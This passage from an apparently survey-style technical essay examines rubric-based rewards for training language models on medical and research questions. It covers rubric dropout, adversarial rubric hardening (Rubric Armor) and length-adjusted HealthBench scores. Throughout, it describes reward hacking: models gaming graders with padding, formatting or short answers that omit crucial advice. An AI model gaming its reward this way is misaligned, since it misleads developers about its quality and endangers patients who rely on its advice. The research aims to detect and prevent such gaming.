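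Such a criterion works only if the grader recognises false statements. Listing specific mistakes makes grading easier, but somebody has to anticipate them. *Rubric Dropout* describes an earlier method, RIFL, that adds a fixed set of negative criteria for known faults, and objects to the extra work of writing them. Model-written pitfalls made no difference in the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues.

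Adding one general criterion did help in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. It required the reply to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. The consensus score rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with additive scoring and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric, and coverage didn't fall. For additive scoring, the improvement was nearly as large as that from regrouping the whole rubric. But the new criterion covers almost the same things as the consensus criteria, so the comparison favours it.

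The grader also applied the new criterion erratically. It marked the criterion "not met" for 54% of the untrained model's answers, and a stronger grader considered about half of a sample of those verdicts unwarranted. Adding medical terms to the answers raised the share marked "not met" to 82%, while deleting the most important sentence raised it only to 57%. The criterion mostly discouraged extra detail, so a model could satisfy it with a short answer that leaves out the crucial advice.

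*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* uses a much stronger penalty, in which any safety-critical error reduces the score for the whole answer to zero. If this rule were used as a training reward, false alarms would do more damage. A grader that checked for five possible errors and wrongly reported each one 3% of the time would give zero to 14% of safe answers. A model might also learn to avoid specific advice, because vague advice is less likely to contain an identifiable error.

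### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric lets a model earn the same easy points at every training step. For example, opening with a neat bulleted summary can satisfy "well organised" for thousands of questions. *Rubric Dropout* makes these points less predictable by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. All 16 answers to a question are still graded on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable, and the final evaluation uses the full rubric.

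Randomly dropping criteria doesn't change which answer has the higher expected score, but it makes some leads less consistent. Suppose one answer leads by 10 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 10 points because of ten criteria worth 1 point each. If half the criteria are dropped, both leads average 5 points, but the first is either 10 or 0, while the second usually stays between 3 and 7. The researchers suggest that this noise makes models slower to learn shortcuts that exploit one criterion, but they present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

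The same noise affects criteria that deserve a high weight. If "tells the user to call an ambulance" is worth 10 points, dropping half the criteria removes that criterion from half the steps. The researchers mention a variant that never drops essential criteria but haven't tested it.

The trained models had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini graded their outputs during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded them as an independent check. The table shows Claude's scores for the largest model.

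| Test and reward | Highest score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench Hard, half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA, half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. On ResearchQA, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. A developer who stopped training at the right moment would get almost the same medical score without dropout. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the cheap grader's scores kept rising and the independent grader costs about 20 times as much. Dropout needs no extra grading, so it is a sensible precaution when a developer can't afford close monitoring.

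The evidence that medical scores improve is weaker than the table suggests, because nearly every result comes from a single run. For the 4-billion-parameter model, dropping half the criteria appeared to raise the late medical score from 23.2 to 26.2, the largest medical gain in the study, but a repeat run with the same setting scored 23.1, no better than the full rubric. The improvement on ResearchQA is larger and appears at every model size.

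Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria have the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. One medical rubric about a common childhood elbow injury, for example, has three criteria about how rare the injury becomes in older children. The researchers therefore also tested block dropout, which removes similarly worded criteria together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout, but the 2.8 is relative to ordinary dropout's weaker repeat run. Averaging both runs of each method reduces that gain to about 0.9.

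Raising the share of dropped criteria to 60% gave a slightly lower medical score than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. Dropout also can't supply a criterion that the expert forgot. If nearly all the criteria reward including information, nearly all of a random half will too, so a long answer that touches on everything will still score well.

### Attacking a rubric before training

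Developers can also search for loopholes before a model can learn them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this search for model-written rubrics. One model writes a deliberately bad answer that meets every criterion, and a separate judge confirms that the answer's fault is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or sooner if three in a row produce no accepted change.

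In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer named Paris. An answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia got full marks, so the revised rubric also checked where the answer placed the city. The system can thus find missing penalties that a rubric writer might never have thought of.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. The revised rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. When a model only described possible faults, without writing an actual bad answer, the figure was 71.7%. The revisions added few criteria. On one group of tests, the average rose from 4.4 to 4.7.

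They then used the rubrics to train three small models on 2,000 real user requests. Their rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure. For the smallest model, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best competing method. A competing method did better on the other two combinations, but its lead disappeared once the comparison controlled for length and formatting.

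This is indirect evidence that the method reduces gaming, because Yang and colleagues didn't track whether the training grader's scores drifted away from those of a stronger one. They also didn't test expert-written rubrics, which may have fewer obvious gaps to repair. The method takes several rounds of model calls for every question, and a mistaken judge can introduce a bad criterion. It also protects only against attacks that the attacking model can produce. A model in training tries thousands of answers and may find other attacks, including ways to fool the grader that no change to the criteria would prevent.

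Updating the rubric during training could catch some of these. Rezaei and colleagues proposed this in 2025, using comparisons between pairs of answers to find new criteria. Yang and colleagues object that such methods learn from whatever answers are available, not from deliberate attempts to exploit the rubric. The objection is weaker if the answers come from the model in training, since they will contain its shortcuts as soon as it learns them. But each update then comes after the model has begun to benefit from the shortcut. Updating the rubric also changes what the reward means, so a developer needs a separate, fixed test to measure progress.

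### Adjusting scores for length

OpenAI now corrects its published HealthBench scores for the length of the answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a developer could otherwise use longer answers to raise scores without making a model more useful. The correction is

adjusted score = raw score − rate × (characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

OpenAI estimated the rate by running several of its models at different levels of verbosity. It is 2.99 points for HealthBench, 3.92 for HealthBench Hard, a subset of difficult conversations, and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, which tests clinicians' uses. For the consensus criteria it is only 0.20, so length apparently helps much less there.

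| Model | Raw HealthBench score | Average characters | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score but the lowest adjusted score. After the adjustment, GPT-5.5 is 2.5 points ahead of GPT-5.4 but still slightly behind GPT-5, which is several versions older. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.5 leads with or without the adjustment.

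The effect can be just as large between models from different companies. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives length-adjusted HealthBench Hard scores of 25.3 for KMed-31B and 41.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Their answers averaged about 4,100 and 1,700 characters respectively, which implies raw scores of roughly 42 and 39. Without the adjustment, KMed-31B would have scored higher.

The adjustment removes the average benefit of writing more, but it penalises useful text and padding equally. A paragraph on how to recognise sepsis incurs the same penalty as a paragraph of the same length on vitamins. The 2,000-character reference point is also the same for a one-line question and a complicated case. Because the rates come from OpenAI's models, they may be too high or too low for models that use their extra words differently.

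Short answers receive a bonus, which creates a new loophole. By the published formula, a blank reply that met no criteria would score 12 on HealthBench and 16 on HealthBench Hard. A training reward with the same bonus could push a weak model towards saying very little. Multiplying the score by a length factor instead would avoid this, because a reply that met no criteria would still score zero. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a factor for a model that transcribes documents. The factor reduces the credit for content when the output is much longer or shorter than the reference text. Open-ended medical questions have no reference text to set the right length, so an expert would have to choose it.

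Developers already adapt to the length adjustment. In *MDIA* (2026), developers told a system of several cooperating models to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters on HealthBench Professional, and its average answer length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. In their data, answers of 4,000 to 5,000 characters averaged a rubric score of 0.71, compared with 0.68 for answers of 2,000 to 3,000. If those are raw scores, the adjustment lowers them to about 0.64 and 0.67, which reverses their order. Answers under 2,000 characters scored 0.47 because they left out required points. The developers chose the shorter target to fit the scoring rule, though it may well suit clinicians better.

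Rubric training doesn't always produce longer answers. In *Health-SCORE*, the original model's answers averaged 683 tokens, compared with 425 after training on human-written rubrics and 364 after training on the project's own reusable criteria. The researchers caution that a model that gives short answers may still take shortcuts. A brief reply can name the right condition and satisfy a careless grader while omitting the advice to call an ambulance, and no adjustment for length would detect that omission.
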